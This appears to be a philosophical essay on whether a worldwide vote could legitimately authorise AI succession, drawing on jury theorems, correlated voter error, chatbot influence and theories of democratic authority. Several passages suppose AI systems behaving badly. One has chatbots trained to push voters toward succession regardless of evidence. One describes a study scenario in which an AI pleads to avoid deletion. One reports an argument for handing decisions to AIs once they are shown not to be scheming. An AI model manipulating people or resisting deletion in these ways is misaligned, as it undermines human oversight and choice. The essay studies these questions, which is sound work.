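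Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in the expected order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The first difference is greater if the number of deaths matters most, and the second is greater if the loss of humanity's whole future matters most.

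The researchers gave the question to five groups of British participants in different versions. The share who thought the second step was greater, and so found extinction uniquely bad, was:

- 23% when they read only the basic description
- 44% when the victims were zebras instead of people
- 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them
- 50% when a short text asked them to consider the long-term consequences
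- 77% when they learned that the survivors' descendants would have an extremely long and happy future

Some of these changes were reasonable. A future without war or depression is worth more than an average one, so people who learned that they would be giving one up had a good reason to answer differently. The effect of the reminder about long-term consequences is more troubling. The reminder added almost nothing that a thoughtful person couldn't have worked out alone, since everybody knows that extinct species don't recover. Yet it more than doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, and in an American sample it raised that share from 19% to 39%.

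If there is a correct answer, at least one version of the question led many people to the wrong one. Someone drafting a ballot on succession could probably gain or lose many votes with a single sentence about the distant future. But we can't tell from these experiments which way that sentence would push people, because the extinction they described left nothing behind. If the successors preserved human knowledge and lived happily for a million years, a reminder about the long term might make people more willing to be replaced.

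The order of the questions could also affect the result. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers experiments in which people judged several moral dilemmas in different orders. Some dilemmas asked about saving five people from a runaway trolley, either by diverting it towards one person or by pushing somebody in front of it. The review concludes that order probably affects people's answers to hard cases, though not to easy ones, and that an earlier case tends to make later judgments stricter. If a ballot first asked whether machines may kill people to make room for themselves, fewer voters might then approve of a peaceful succession.

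The same review gives much less support to the claim that people condemn more when they feel disgusted. It found signs that journals had published the positive results and left out the negative ones. So not every irrelevant influence sways moral judgment. But a voter's competence depends partly on how the ballot question is worded, and an estimate obtained with one wording may not hold for another.

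### The moral record

History may be a better guide. Majorities of those who could vote have supported or tolerated slavery, and for a long time they kept women from voting. In 1857, the white men of Oregon rejected slavery by about three to one, but on the same day a larger majority, about eight to one, wrongly voted to bar free Black people from the state.

Majorities have also put some of these wrongs right. In 1959, about two-thirds of the Swiss men who voted refused to let women vote in national elections. In 1971, about two-thirds agreed to it. Goodin and Estlund's method would have put the voters' competence at about two-thirds or one-third in both years. If women should have had the vote all along, the correct figure was about one-third in 1959 and two-thirds in 1971, though the electorate was much the same and the question almost identical.

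People can cite 1971 as a reason to trust majorities, or 1959 and Oregon as reasons to distrust them, but we can't estimate from these examples how often majorities are right. We would need a fair sample of all the moral questions that majorities have decided. The ones we remember are mostly scandals and the reforms that ended them, because historians rarely write about routine, sensible decisions.

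We would also have to judge the majorities' answers by our own moral views. If most people today share those views, recent majorities will score better than old ones. That may be because people have made moral progress, but voters in 1857 could have judged their ancestors in the same way and also concluded that they had improved.

Some have tried to avoid this problem by judging voters on something easier to measure. Williams reports that William Berger and Adam Sales found that voters in US presidential elections since 1980 had chosen the candidate who was better for economic growth more often than not. Williams replies that the candidate who is better for growth isn't always the right one to elect. For AI succession, it is hard to think of a measure that could stand in for the right answer even as well as growth does in elections.

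A good record on women's suffrage might not carry over to AI successors, because the Swiss could try the reform in some places first. Several cantons let women vote in local matters after 1959, so men elsewhere could see that family life had not collapsed. The comparison would be much closer if a few cantons could try out AI successors for a decade and then reverse the decision if they wished.

The historical cases suggest that mistakes may be more likely when voters decide what a group without a vote can have, as they did in Oregon and Switzerland. A successionist could say that a ballot on succession would be another such case, since every voter would be human. An opponent can answer that Swiss women, unlike the successors, already existed, but this answer would be weaker if some machines already had experiences by the time of the vote.

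### How to mark a loyal vote

Goodin and Estlund imagine an electorate that is 90% white and 10% black and splits 90 to 10 on a racially charged issue. One could conclude that voters have a competence of 0.9, but it would be at least as natural to suspect that they had voted by race. If a vote on succession went 95 to 5 for humanity, a successionist might similarly suspect that people had voted for their own species.

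The writer Matthew Barnett thinks this kind of bias is common even among people who study the long-term future. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he argues that they automatically favour humans over artificial beings, and that anyone who wants to treat the two very differently should give an ethical reason beyond the fact that AIs aren't human. But he doesn't think every objection to replacement is a prejudice. He says human extinction would be a devastating tragedy and that he doesn't want anybody to be forcibly replaced.

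A reply to Barnett cites a survey of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. About 47% disagreed that most of the future's expected value will come from digital minds or other nonbiological beings, while 22% agreed. Among those who considered AI risk a top priority, 30% disagreed and 37% agreed. Perhaps people lose a bias towards humans when they think harder about AI. Or people who already expect a great deal from digital minds may be more likely to become interested in AI, or people interested in AI may pick up the opposite bias from their friends. Effective altruists are a small and unusual group, so the survey is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

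A biased voter can still be right. If the successors' world would be worse, someone who votes no out of blind loyalty to humanity gives the right answer, but she would also have voted no if it were better. Suppose that 95% of people would vote no if the successors' world were worse, and 90% would vote no if it were better. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the average voter is right 52.5% of the time, which is better than chance. Yet the majority votes no in both cases, so a "no" result is no evidence that the successors' world would be worse. The exact share would help only if somebody already knew to expect 95% in one case and 90% in the other.

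All of this assumes that a correct answer gives no weight to loyalty to humanity. Many people would disagree, and compare that loyalty to love of one's own family. Which votes we should count as correct depends heavily on whether they are right.

Imagine 100 voters, of whom 30 say that succession would be better and 70 say that it wouldn't. Forty of the 70 think the successors would have worse lives than people do. The other 30 think the successors would have better lives, but believe that humans should put humanity first. Suppose the successors would have better lives. If an impartial comparison of those lives settles the question, only the 30 who said yes were right, and the voters' competence was 0.3. If humans are right to put humanity first, and this outweighs the difference in quality of life, the 70 who said no were right, and the voters' competence was 0.7.

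Nobody can say whether voters are better than chance at judging successors without first deciding whether loyalty to humanity is a mistake. That is one of the hardest moral questions in the dispute, and one that a vote was supposed to help answer. A defender of the vote would have a stronger case if she asked people questions to which loyalty is irrelevant, such as whether machines of a certain kind would keep their promises. Researchers could test such judgments on existing AI systems and find out whether the public gets them right more often than not.

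## How far voters' judgments are independent

Voters who are usually right can all go wrong together if they rely on the same faulty source, and adding more voters who rely on it doesn't help. If a hundred passengers set their watches by a station clock that is ten minutes slow, they will all miss the same train, even if they never spoke to each other.

The case for trusting a majority on AI successors assumes that voters' judgments are mostly independent. If they aren't, a margin of 1,000 votes no longer gives odds anywhere near 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1.

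### Why a secret ballot isn't enough

A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on jury theorems, it doesn't make the votes independent. Votes can still have a common cause, meaning anything that affects many of them at once. For example, voters may have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts, or had to think in the same heatwave.

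In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The government prevents them from communicating and adopts the majority view. But the advisers all use the same theories to interpret the same figures, which make the banks look much healthier than they are. If one adviser is wrong, the figures were probably misleading, so the others are probably wrong too. Hiring another thousand advisers who read the same figures wouldn't fix this.

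Voters on AI successors would share some sources of error but not others. A nurse in Manila and a farmer in Ethiopia have led such different lives that their mistakes about what human life is worth may be fairly independent. But if both get their facts about the machines from the same few companies, they will probably be right or wrong together about whether the machines are conscious.

Votes can be correlated even if voters share no evidence, because one answer may be easier to recognise than the other. In their handbook chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of guilt, which may be easier to detect than innocence. People might also find it easier to recognise a terrible world of successors than a good one. A huge electorate might then vote no whether the world would be terrible or good, just as it might out of loyalty to humanity.

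### As good as the evidence

Dietrich and Spiekermann think that no real electorate is anywhere near as reliable as Condorcet's theorem implies, and they blame the assumption of independence.

The usual solution is to hold the common causes fixed. Once we know exactly what the economic advisers read and how they learned to interpret it, we learn nothing more about the rest from hearing that one of them was wrong. The Conditional Jury Theorem therefore assumes that, whatever the common causes are, voters judge independently given those causes and all have the same probability of being right, above one half. As the electorate grows, the majority then becomes almost certain to be right, as in Condorcet's version.

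It is hardly ever plausible to assume both that voters make mistakes independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. For example, an innocent man might look exactly like the murderer in the security footage. If we hold the footage fixed, the jurors' mistakes may well be independent, but nearly all the jurors will convict him, so each juror's chance of being right is far below one half. If we average over many trials instead, jurors are probably right more often than not, but they will be wrong together whenever the footage is misleading.

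Dietrich and Spiekermann's solution is a theorem that assumes less about voters' competence. Voters may do badly when circumstances mislead them, as long as their competence is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. For example, it must be 0.6 at least as often as it is 0.4. Reliability still rises with group size, but it levels off. A huge electorate is almost always right when the shared evidence and other common causes favour the truth, and right half the time when they favour neither answer.

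Suppose that the shared evidence is helpful on 70% of questions, misleading on 20% and neutral on 10%, and that each voter is right with probability 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 respectively. A huge electorate would then be right 75% of the time, because it would get nearly all the helpful questions right and half the neutral ones. A group of 101 voters would already be right about 74% of the time, so adding four billion more would gain only about one percentage point. If the votes were independent, with the same average competence of 0.55, a huge electorate would almost never be wrong.

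A large margin doesn't help much either. If four billion people split 60 to 40, the evidence must have been either helpful or misleading, since neutral evidence would have produced a near tie. Helpful evidence is three and a half times as common as misleading evidence, so the odds that the majority is right are 3.5 to 1, and would be the same with forty billion voters.

Even the weaker assumption about competence can fail. Suppose that voters have a competence of 0.9 on 45% of questions and 0.4 on the other 55%. A voter chosen at random is right 62.5% of the time, but a huge electorate is right only 45% of the time, because its majority is wrong whenever voters are even slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

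We don't know which of these examples is more like a vote on succession, because there have been no earlier successions to learn from.

### One source that many people copy

Jury theorists often represent a common cause as an opinion leader, a single source whose judgment each voter copies with some probability. It could be a preacher, a newspaper or a chatbot. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) traces the model to work by Boland, Proschan and Tong in 1989.

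Suppose that the voters and the leader all have a competence of 0.55. Each voter copies the leader with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise judges for herself. Her chance of being right depends on the leader:

- If the leader is right, it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.64.
- If the leader is wrong, it is 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44, because she can be right only by judging for herself.

In a huge electorate, the majority will almost certainly agree with the leader, whether the leader is right or wrong. The majority is therefore right 55% of the time, as often as a single voter, and as often as if everyone had copied the leader, even though four-fifths of the voters thought for themselves.

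When the leader is wrong, the majority can still be right only if enough people judge for themselves. If p is the probability that a voter who judges independently is right, and π is the probability that a voter copies the leader, then (1 − π)p must be above one half, so π must be below 1 − 1/(2p). For p = 0.55, that limit is about 0.09. For p = 0.51, which would make a majority of billions of independent voters almost infallible, it is about 0.02.

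Karge converts the probability of copying into a more familiar measure, the correlation between two people's votes. If the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation equals the probability of copying squared. In the example it is 0.2 squared, or 0.04, so two voters chosen at random give the same answer 52.5% of the time instead of 50.5%. This small correlation is enough to make a nearly infallible electorate only as reliable as one voter.

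With an equally competent leader, the limits for other voters are:

| Voters' competence | Copying must stay below | Correlation must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.008 |
| 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

If the correlation were 0.1, voters would need a competence above 0.73. If it were 0.25 or more, even perfect competence wouldn't be enough, because people would copy the leader at least half the time.

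Copying can make the majority more or less reliable, depending on how competent the voters are. If the leader had a competence of 0.9 and people copied more often than the limit allows, the majority would be right 90% of the time, but a huge electorate of independent voters with a competence of 0.55 could do better. If the voters had a competence of only 0.45, perhaps because a popular film had given most of them a false idea of AI, a huge electorate voting independently would almost certainly reach the wrong verdict. If those voters copied the leader slightly more than 9% of the time, the majority would be right 90% of the time. So anyone who doubts that the public can judge successors has some reason to welcome a well-informed source that many people trust, although the vote would then be evidence of what that source thinks.

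### Neighbours and broadcasters

A defender can reply that people have always influenced each other and that mild dependence does no harm. Mathematicians have shown that mild dependence is sometimes harmless. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews the main results. In 1992 Krishna Ladha worked out how dependent voters can be, given their average competence, with the majority still doing better than the average voter. In 2017 Marcus Pivato proved that a huge electorate can still be almost certain to find the truth if the average covariance between voters, a measure of how far their votes vary together, shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

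Pivato's condition allows a lot of local influence. Suppose four billion voters live in villages of 151 people, where the votes of any two people in the same village have a correlation of 0.5 and people in different villages vote independently. A mistake can easily spread through a village, but not to other villages. The overall vote share would then vary by chance about as much as it would among 53 million independent voters, which is very little.

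Now suppose that villagers ignore their neighbours, but everybody copies the same broadcaster 10% of the time. If voters and broadcaster have a competence of 0.55, the correlation between any two voters is only 0.01. This influence is far weaker than that of neighbours, but it does far more damage because it reaches everyone. When the broadcaster is wrong, each voter's chance of being right falls to 0.495, and the majority in a large enough electorate is almost certainly wrong.

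Groups with the same competence and the same pairwise correlations can still differ greatly in how often their majority is right, a point Braha and de Aguiar credit to Serguei Kaniovski. Suppose that, instead of listening to a broadcaster, voters all have a competence of 0.59975 in good weather and 0.50025 in bad weather, and each kind of weather is equally common. Their average competence is still 0.55 and the correlation is still 0.01, but the majority of a huge electorate is now almost always right, because voters are slightly better than chance even in bad weather. A defender who finds that voters are only weakly correlated therefore also has to know what causes the correlation.

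### What happens when people hear each other

Experiments on social influence seem at first to contradict each other. In one, *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) had 144 people make simple estimates and found that even mild social influence could spoil the group's judgment in three ways. People's estimates became more alike, but the group's error did not shrink. The truth ended up near the edge of the range of estimates, which made the range a worse guide to observers. People also grew more confident without becoming more accurate.

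Becker, Brackbill and colleagues (2017) got a more encouraging result in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. They asked people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in food, and varied who could communicate with whom. The groups' estimates improved in decentralised networks, where nobody had unusual influence, but got worse in centralised ones.

When people revise their guesses towards other people's, the group's average can become more or less accurate. Suppose a meal contains 500 calories and three people guess 500, 700 and 900, averaging 700. If the person who guessed 500 keeps that guess and the others move halfway towards the average, the new guesses are 500, 700 and 800, and the average improves to 667. If everybody instead moves halfway towards the guess of 900, the new guesses are 700, 800 and 900, and the average worsens to 800.

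In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (2022), Centola names centralisation as the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. But in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total and found that the effect of centralisation depends on how people's first estimates are distributed. A very influential person may help if most people start out on the wrong side of the truth.

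A decentralised discussion helps most if the people nearest the truth are the least likely to change their minds. This may be roughly true of calorie estimates, since someone who cooks for a living has good reason to be confident. It is less plausible for AI successors, since Torres and Faggella are both very confident and at least one of them is wrong.

Braha and de Aguiar's model suggests that discussion can do harm even without a famous voice. Its voters know nothing themselves but listen to a few leaders who never change their minds. If three leaders are right and two are wrong, and each voter listens only to one leader chosen at random, 60% will vote correctly on average and the majority of a huge electorate will almost certainly be right. But if voters mostly copy each other, opinions that become common early by chance spread. When voters do nothing but copy whoever they meet, leader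 or neighbour, the model implies that the majority of a huge electorate ends up right only about 69% of the time. In their simulations, networks with a few very well-connected people did worse than networks in which people were connected mainly to their neighbours.

The timing of the vote matters for a similar reason. Suppose people vote one after another in public, and each has a 55% chance of being right on her own. Once one answer is two votes ahead, the next person should ignore her own judgment and vote for the leading answer, and so should everyone after her. If people go by their own judgment when the choice is evenly balanced, the whole electorate settles on the wrong answer about 40% of the time. Economists call this an informational cascade. A worldwide vote on succession could suffer from it if a few countries voted early and published their results, so it would be safer to count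 all the votes at the end.

### Conformity about right and wrong

Moral opinions affect people's reputations in a way that estimates of calories usually don't. Hill and Garner, in *Virtue Signalling and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, ask whether agreement among people who express moral views partly to look good is strong evidence that those views are true. They doubt that such people are independent enough for Condorcet's theorem to apply, but don't claim to rule it out.

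Some people hide their opinions, while others sincerely adopt the opinions of those around them. In one survey experiment, 31% of Americans concealed a wish to restrict immigration when interviewers asked them directly. A secret ballot should largely solve the problem of concealment.

A secret ballot does little to prevent sincere conformity. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people who judged the length of lines alone made mistakes 1% of the time. This rose to 37% when they first heard several actors agree on a wrong answer. Hill and Garner also cite a review of many such experiments, which found that people conformed just as much when the group wouldn't learn their answers. In a 2012 experiment on moral conformity, 80% of participants changed their answers in a group that disagreed with them, and they didn't change them back when the researchers asked again in private.

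The philosopher Neil Levy, whom Hill and Garner criticise, replies that people don't copy blindly. Even young children will reject an implausible claim from a parent and believe a more plausible one from a stranger. Hill and Garner accept this but don't think it makes people independent enough.

The opinion-leader model suggests that Levy's point could be more important than they allow. The majority can be reliable even if voters often copy the leader when the leader is right, as long as they rarely do so when the leader is wrong. If voters with a competence of 0.55 copied the leader 20% of the time when the leader was right but only 5% of the time when the leader was wrong, each would still have a 0.52 chance of being right when the leader was wrong, and a huge electorate would almost certainly reach the correct verdict.

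People can filter out bad claims only if they have some way to recognise them. A voter who hears that a new kind of machine is happy can't check this directly, the way a child can touch a stove to find out whether it is cold. She can judge only whether the claim sounds plausible, and the people most likely to tell her so know how to make it sound plausible.

### What voters gain by talking

Dietrich and Spiekermann think discussion before a vote helps, though some writers have concluded that voters shouldn't talk to each other because it makes them less independent. When voters exchange evidence, that evidence becomes one of the common causes that Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem already holds fixed, so discussion doesn't undermine the theorem. People who have heard more evidence are also likely to judge better.

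Suppose three people each have one clue about the correct answer. One clue is reliable 80% of the time and the other two 60% of the time. If the three vote without talking, the majority is right 74.4% of the time. If they first compare clues and notice that one is much better than the others, they will all follow it and be right 80% of the time. Their votes are then completely dependent, since they always vote the same way, but the group is more reliable than when they voted separately.

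When three voters agree after discussing a question, their agreement isn't three independent pieces of evidence. A unanimous vote after a good discussion may be very reliable, but that reliability comes from what the voters shared, so discussion can't supply evidence that none of them has. For example, if nobody knew whether AI successors would be conscious, a citizens' assembly wouldn't find out by talking.

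*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments on how audience members at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires and a TED conference in Vancouver discussed such questions. In one scenario, a laboratory has built an AI that is indistinguishable from human intelligence and appears to be self-aware. The AI says it is afraid and asks the researchers not to delete it, but they follow their protocol and delete it. People rated how acceptable this was from 0 to 10, then discussed it in groups of three for up to two minutes.

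Most people were fairly comfortable with the deletion. In Buenos Aires, the average rating was 6.6 before the discussion and 6.8 when people gave new private ratings afterwards. Opinions became slightly more spread out, so two minutes of talk didn't bring the audience closer to agreement. Groups that reached agreement averaged 7.2 in Buenos Aires and 8.1 in Vancouver, but those averages leave out the groups that couldn't agree. We also can't tell from the experiment whether people judged correctly, because nobody knows the right rating.

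Across all the scenarios, which also covered subjects such as abortion, groups agreed more often when they included someone with a moderate opinion and a lot of confidence. Navajas and colleagues call these people "confident grays" and found that they had the most influence on the group's rating. This influence does little harm in a large electorate if each group has a different confident gray, since each one sways only two others and different people will make different mistakes. A chatbot that gives balanced, confident answers could have the same influence on millions of conversations at once.

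### When everybody asks the same machine

If voters asked chatbots about AI successors, a few companies' systems could become opinion leaders for much of the world. Voters might try to avoid this by asking several chatbots. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions with known answers to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are old models and much weaker than current ones. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

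If equally accurate sources have errors with a correlation of 0.77, averaging three sources is about as good as averaging 1.2 independent ones (Spiro gives 1.3). Correlation also limits human crowds. If the errors of every pair of people have a correlation of 0.1, averaging four billion estimates is only about as good as averaging ten independent ones.

The figure of 0.77 probably exaggerates how far the models share mistaken beliefs. Spiro counted an error as the model's probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. By this measure, two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. This matters because two of the three models did barely better than a forecaster who always says 50%, once Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. The comparison with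 humans is also rough, because the human figures come from other research.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced people, using 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but Spiro detected no influence after allowing for everybody's movement towards the truth.

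This is weak evidence that chatbots don't affect people's judgment. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so the forecasters had little reason to defer to them. Spiro also took the later human forecasts from early 2023, before any of the three models existed, so the forecasters could have consulted only earlier models. A voter who has never thought about machine consciousness might rely on a chatbot much more than a forecaster would.

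Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters tended to go wrong on the same subjects as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. There were only five subjects, so this could easily be luck, but it is what we would expect if the models had learned people's mistakes from their writing. Someone who worries that films have given her the wrong idea of AI might ask a chatbot for a second opinion and get an answer shaped by the same films.

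Chatbots could also weaken the best argument for a very large electorate, which is that people from different traditions make different mistakes. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review evidence that the models tend to reflect the views of English-speaking, wealthier populations. They fear a loop in which people pick up the models' habits and then write text that future models learn from. Much of their evidence concerns style, such as a loss of variety in Reddit posts and scientific writing, and people who write alike may still think differently. Still, if the nurse and the farmer asked the same chatbot what makes a life go well, their votes might reflect less of what each had learned from her own life.

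Another problem is that the chatbots voters consult about succession may have a stake in the result. They could be early versions of the successors, or products of the companies that hope to build them.

Suppose a chatbot recommends succession whether or not the successors' world would be better. If voters with a competence of 0.55 copy it more than about 9% of the time, "yes" wins in both cases, so a victory for "yes" is no evidence that succession would be good. A company might instead train its chatbot to deny that machines could ever matter morally, so that customers don't feel guilty about using it. "No" would then win in both cases.

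If voters follow a chatbot's advice, a search for correlated errors might not reveal its influence. Karge shows that the covariance between votes depends only on how often people copy a leader and how competent that leader is, and that it falls to zero if the leader is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. Given the correct answer, a chatbot that always says yes is certain to be one or the other, so the voters' mistakes would look independent even if the chatbot had decided the result. It would be more useful to describe some wonderful successors and some terrible ones to the chatbot and see whether its advice changes.

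## Whether being right gives the majority authority

Suppose AI succession wins a worldwide vote, and the majority is 95% likely to be right that the successors' world would be better. Helen voted no. She now has to decide whether to go along with the result and whether to keep believing it is wrong. She could do both, as people on the losing side of an ordinary election do.

### Why knowing best isn't enough

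In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid other people's actions by command. He calls a command legitimate if the process that produced it makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce it. Helen would therefore have a duty to cooperate in the handover if the majority had authority, and officials could rightly make her cooperate if its command were legitimate.

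Estlund argues that being right is not enough to give someone authority. A person may know what the law should be without having the right to make it. Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows far more about a patient's body than the patient does, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

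Estlund made the same point about religion in a 2006 debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound. If whoever knew best were entitled to rule, Catholics would be entitled to rule everybody else if their beliefs were correct, and if they were powerful enough, they wouldn't need to ask the rest of us. Estlund thinks better judgment justifies power only if the claim to have better judgment is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, including many mistaken ones. A reasonable person could easily doubt that a majority was 95% reliable about AI successors, since nobody can check its record. So even if the figure were correct, it wouldn't give the majority authority over her.

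The economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks voters are systematically wrong about economics, replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He added in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people around too, and that doing so without knowing better is even more arrogant. Caplan is right that numbers alone don't explain why anyone should obey. But Estlund doesn't rely on numbers alone. He says in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "what makes you boss?" sometimes has a satisfactory answer.

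Estlund's own answer compares democracy to trial by jury. A jailer must not free a prisoner just because he thinks the jury made a mistake. The verdict binds him partly because trials tend to convict only the guilty, but within limits it binds him even when the jury is wrong. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people in a similar way. Voters together do better than chance, and he conjectures that reasonable people could not all agree that any particular undemocratic system is better. Helen may therefore have to pay a tax that really is unfair. For this, the majority only needs to be somewhat more reliable than a coin flip, not 95% reliable.

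Most people have never agreed to obey their government, so Estlund has to explain where the duty comes from. He argues that if it would be wrong to refuse somebody's authority, refusing doesn't release you from it. For example, a friend who has often helped you might need your help cleaning his garage, under his direction. If it would be wrong to say no, you have to do as he asks, although he can't force you.

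Estlund doesn't extend this to people's bodies or belongings. If you wrongly refuse to lend the friend your car, he still isn't allowed to take it. So even if Helen ought to have agreed to make way for successors, which is a big assumption, that wouldn't entitle anyone to kill her or seize her home.

A handover that left her safe but ended human rule is a harder case. A jury's verdict leaves the jury system in place, but this vote would abolish the system that gave it its authority. Even if people would be wrong to refuse to live under a democracy, they might not be wrong to refuse to live under whatever it votes to replace itself with. The new rulers would need some authority of their own, and reasonable people could reject the claim that they judge better than humans.

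In practice, a vote would probably go against succession, and the dissenter would be someone like Dan Faggella. Estlund's account fits that case much better. If a democracy banned building successors, Faggella would have a duty to obey even if he were right about their worth. He could keep arguing, and a later majority could repeal the ban.

### Acting on reasons one already has

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how good judgment can confer authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that the normal way to justify authority over a person is to show that she would better follow the reasons she already has by obeying the authority's directives than by relying on her own judgment.

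Suppose a captain is bringing her ship into an unfamiliar harbour. She chooses the right channel 60% of the time on her own, and the local pilot chooses it 95% of the time. She already has reason to avoid the rocks, so she should do what the pilot tells her. If she obeyed him only when she agreed with him, she would steer as she would have without him and still be right 60% of the time, so his directive has to replace her judgment rather than just add to it.

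If the majority were more reliable than Helen, as the pilot is more reliable than the captain, she would do better to rely on its judgment about which world is better. But Helen also has reasons for action that don't depend on which world is better. She has made promises to her pupils, she loves her children, and she should not help anyone violate other people's rights. Voters who are excellent at comparing worlds may be no better than she is at weighing these reasons.

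Raz also allowed that on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well. Even if a computer could choose happier marriages than people do, few would think it had the authority to decide whom they marry. Whether to let a machine take over one's own work or household might be such a matter. Whether to end human rule is less clearly one, because each person's choice about that affects everyone else.

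On Raz's account, authority also varies from person to person. A pharmacologist may have no reason to defer to the government about a drug's safety, although her neighbours do. Likewise, the majority could have authority over Helen but not over someone who judged successors better than it did. This causes little trouble when people can each act on their own decision, but handing power to successors would affect everyone, including those who judge better than the majority.

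### Whether the loser should change her mind

Rousseau, who wanted citizens to vote on the common good, thought the losers should change their minds. He says, in a passage Schwartzberg quotes, that losing such a vote "proves nothing more than that I made a mistake". Estlund disagrees, because he thinks people may have to obey a modestly reliable procedure but its results give them no strong reason to change their opinions about justice.

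How far Helen should revise hers depends on how reliable the majority is. Suppose that before the vote she was 80% confident that succession would make the world worse, so her odds were 4 to 1. Suppose also that her evidence is separate from the other voters', and that the majority is equally reliable whichever answer is correct. By Bayes' rule, her confidence after losing should be:

| Reliability of the majority | Helen's confidence that succession would be worse |
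|---|---|
| 55% | 77% |
| 75% | 57% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 95% | 17% |

An outvoted voter should change sides only if the majority's reliability is higher than her own confidence was before the vote. Rousseau is therefore right that she should defer to a very reliable majority, but Estlund is right that she need not defer to a modestly reliable one.

Helen may also know something that most voters don't. If she has worked for an AI company and seen it train its chatbot to recommend succession regardless of the evidence, she should give a yes vote much less weight. And if her 80% already took account of polls that predicted the result, the vote should hardly change that figure.

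Schwartzberg reports a related objection from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, that theories on which the majority is nearly infallible can't explain why dissent after a decision matters. The people who discover what went wrong are often those who lost the vote and kept arguing, and they may persuade a later majority to repeal the law. If everyone who lost a vote concluded that they must have been mistaken, voters would lose this way of correcting mistakes. After replacement, there might be no later majority to persuade.

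### Better judges than the majority

If reliability did give the majority authority, the majority would lose it once somebody else judged better. Estlund thinks that if some people know what a society ought to do, that is a strong but not conclusive reason to give them power. John Stuart Mill had a similar idea in the nineteenth century. According to Schwartzberg, he wanted to extend the vote to all classes but give extra votes to graduates and members of the educated professions. Rule by those who judge best, rather than by everyone, is called epistocracy.

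The same choice arises over which values AI systems should follow. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask whether the people a system affects or experts in ethics should choose those values. They raise two problems for democrats who appeal to the jury theorem. First, the theorem would also support ethicists, who could vote among themselves. Second, the theorem assumes that there are moral facts, while democrats tend to begin from uncertainty about whether there are any.

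The second problem seems less serious, because a democrat can consistently say that a majority is a good guide to moral facts if there are any, and that people should settle the matter fairly if there are none. The first problem is harder to answer, because a large enough group of competent experts could be just as reliable as the public.

Steingrüber and Baum think the democrats have a better argument, based on coercion. Suppose your AI assistant refuses to buy meat. If you can easily use another assistant or go to the shop, nobody has coerced you, so experts could avoid the charge of coercion by making sure people had several AIs with different values to choose from. But more choice wouldn't help Helen, who can change assistants but can't move to another planet where humans still rule. Steingrüber and Baum end by suggesting that a mixture of expert judgment and public input may work best,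 at least for some uses.

Estlund gives a different reason to distrust epistocracy. Educated people may share some trait that distorts their moral judgment by more than their education improves it. Caplan controlled for race, class, gender and religion in his research, but Estlund replies that there could be other traits nobody has thought to look for. Experts on AI, for example, may be unusually fond of machines, which could be why they chose the field.

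AI systems may soon be stronger candidates than any of these experts, since they already match very good human judges at forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another test.

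Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best bots and trailed the professionals by about 12 points. A crowd of AI judges would therefore have to be chosen carefully, which is easy only when there are scores to compare.

### Handing the decision to machines

Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), he argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, and he explicitly prefers Faggella's "worthy successor" to permanent human rule. These systems would study moral arguments and change their values in response. Before any handover, he wants strong evidence that they aren't secretly scheming, that they are excellent philosophers with stable preferences,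 and that they have done well at smaller tasks such as running a company.

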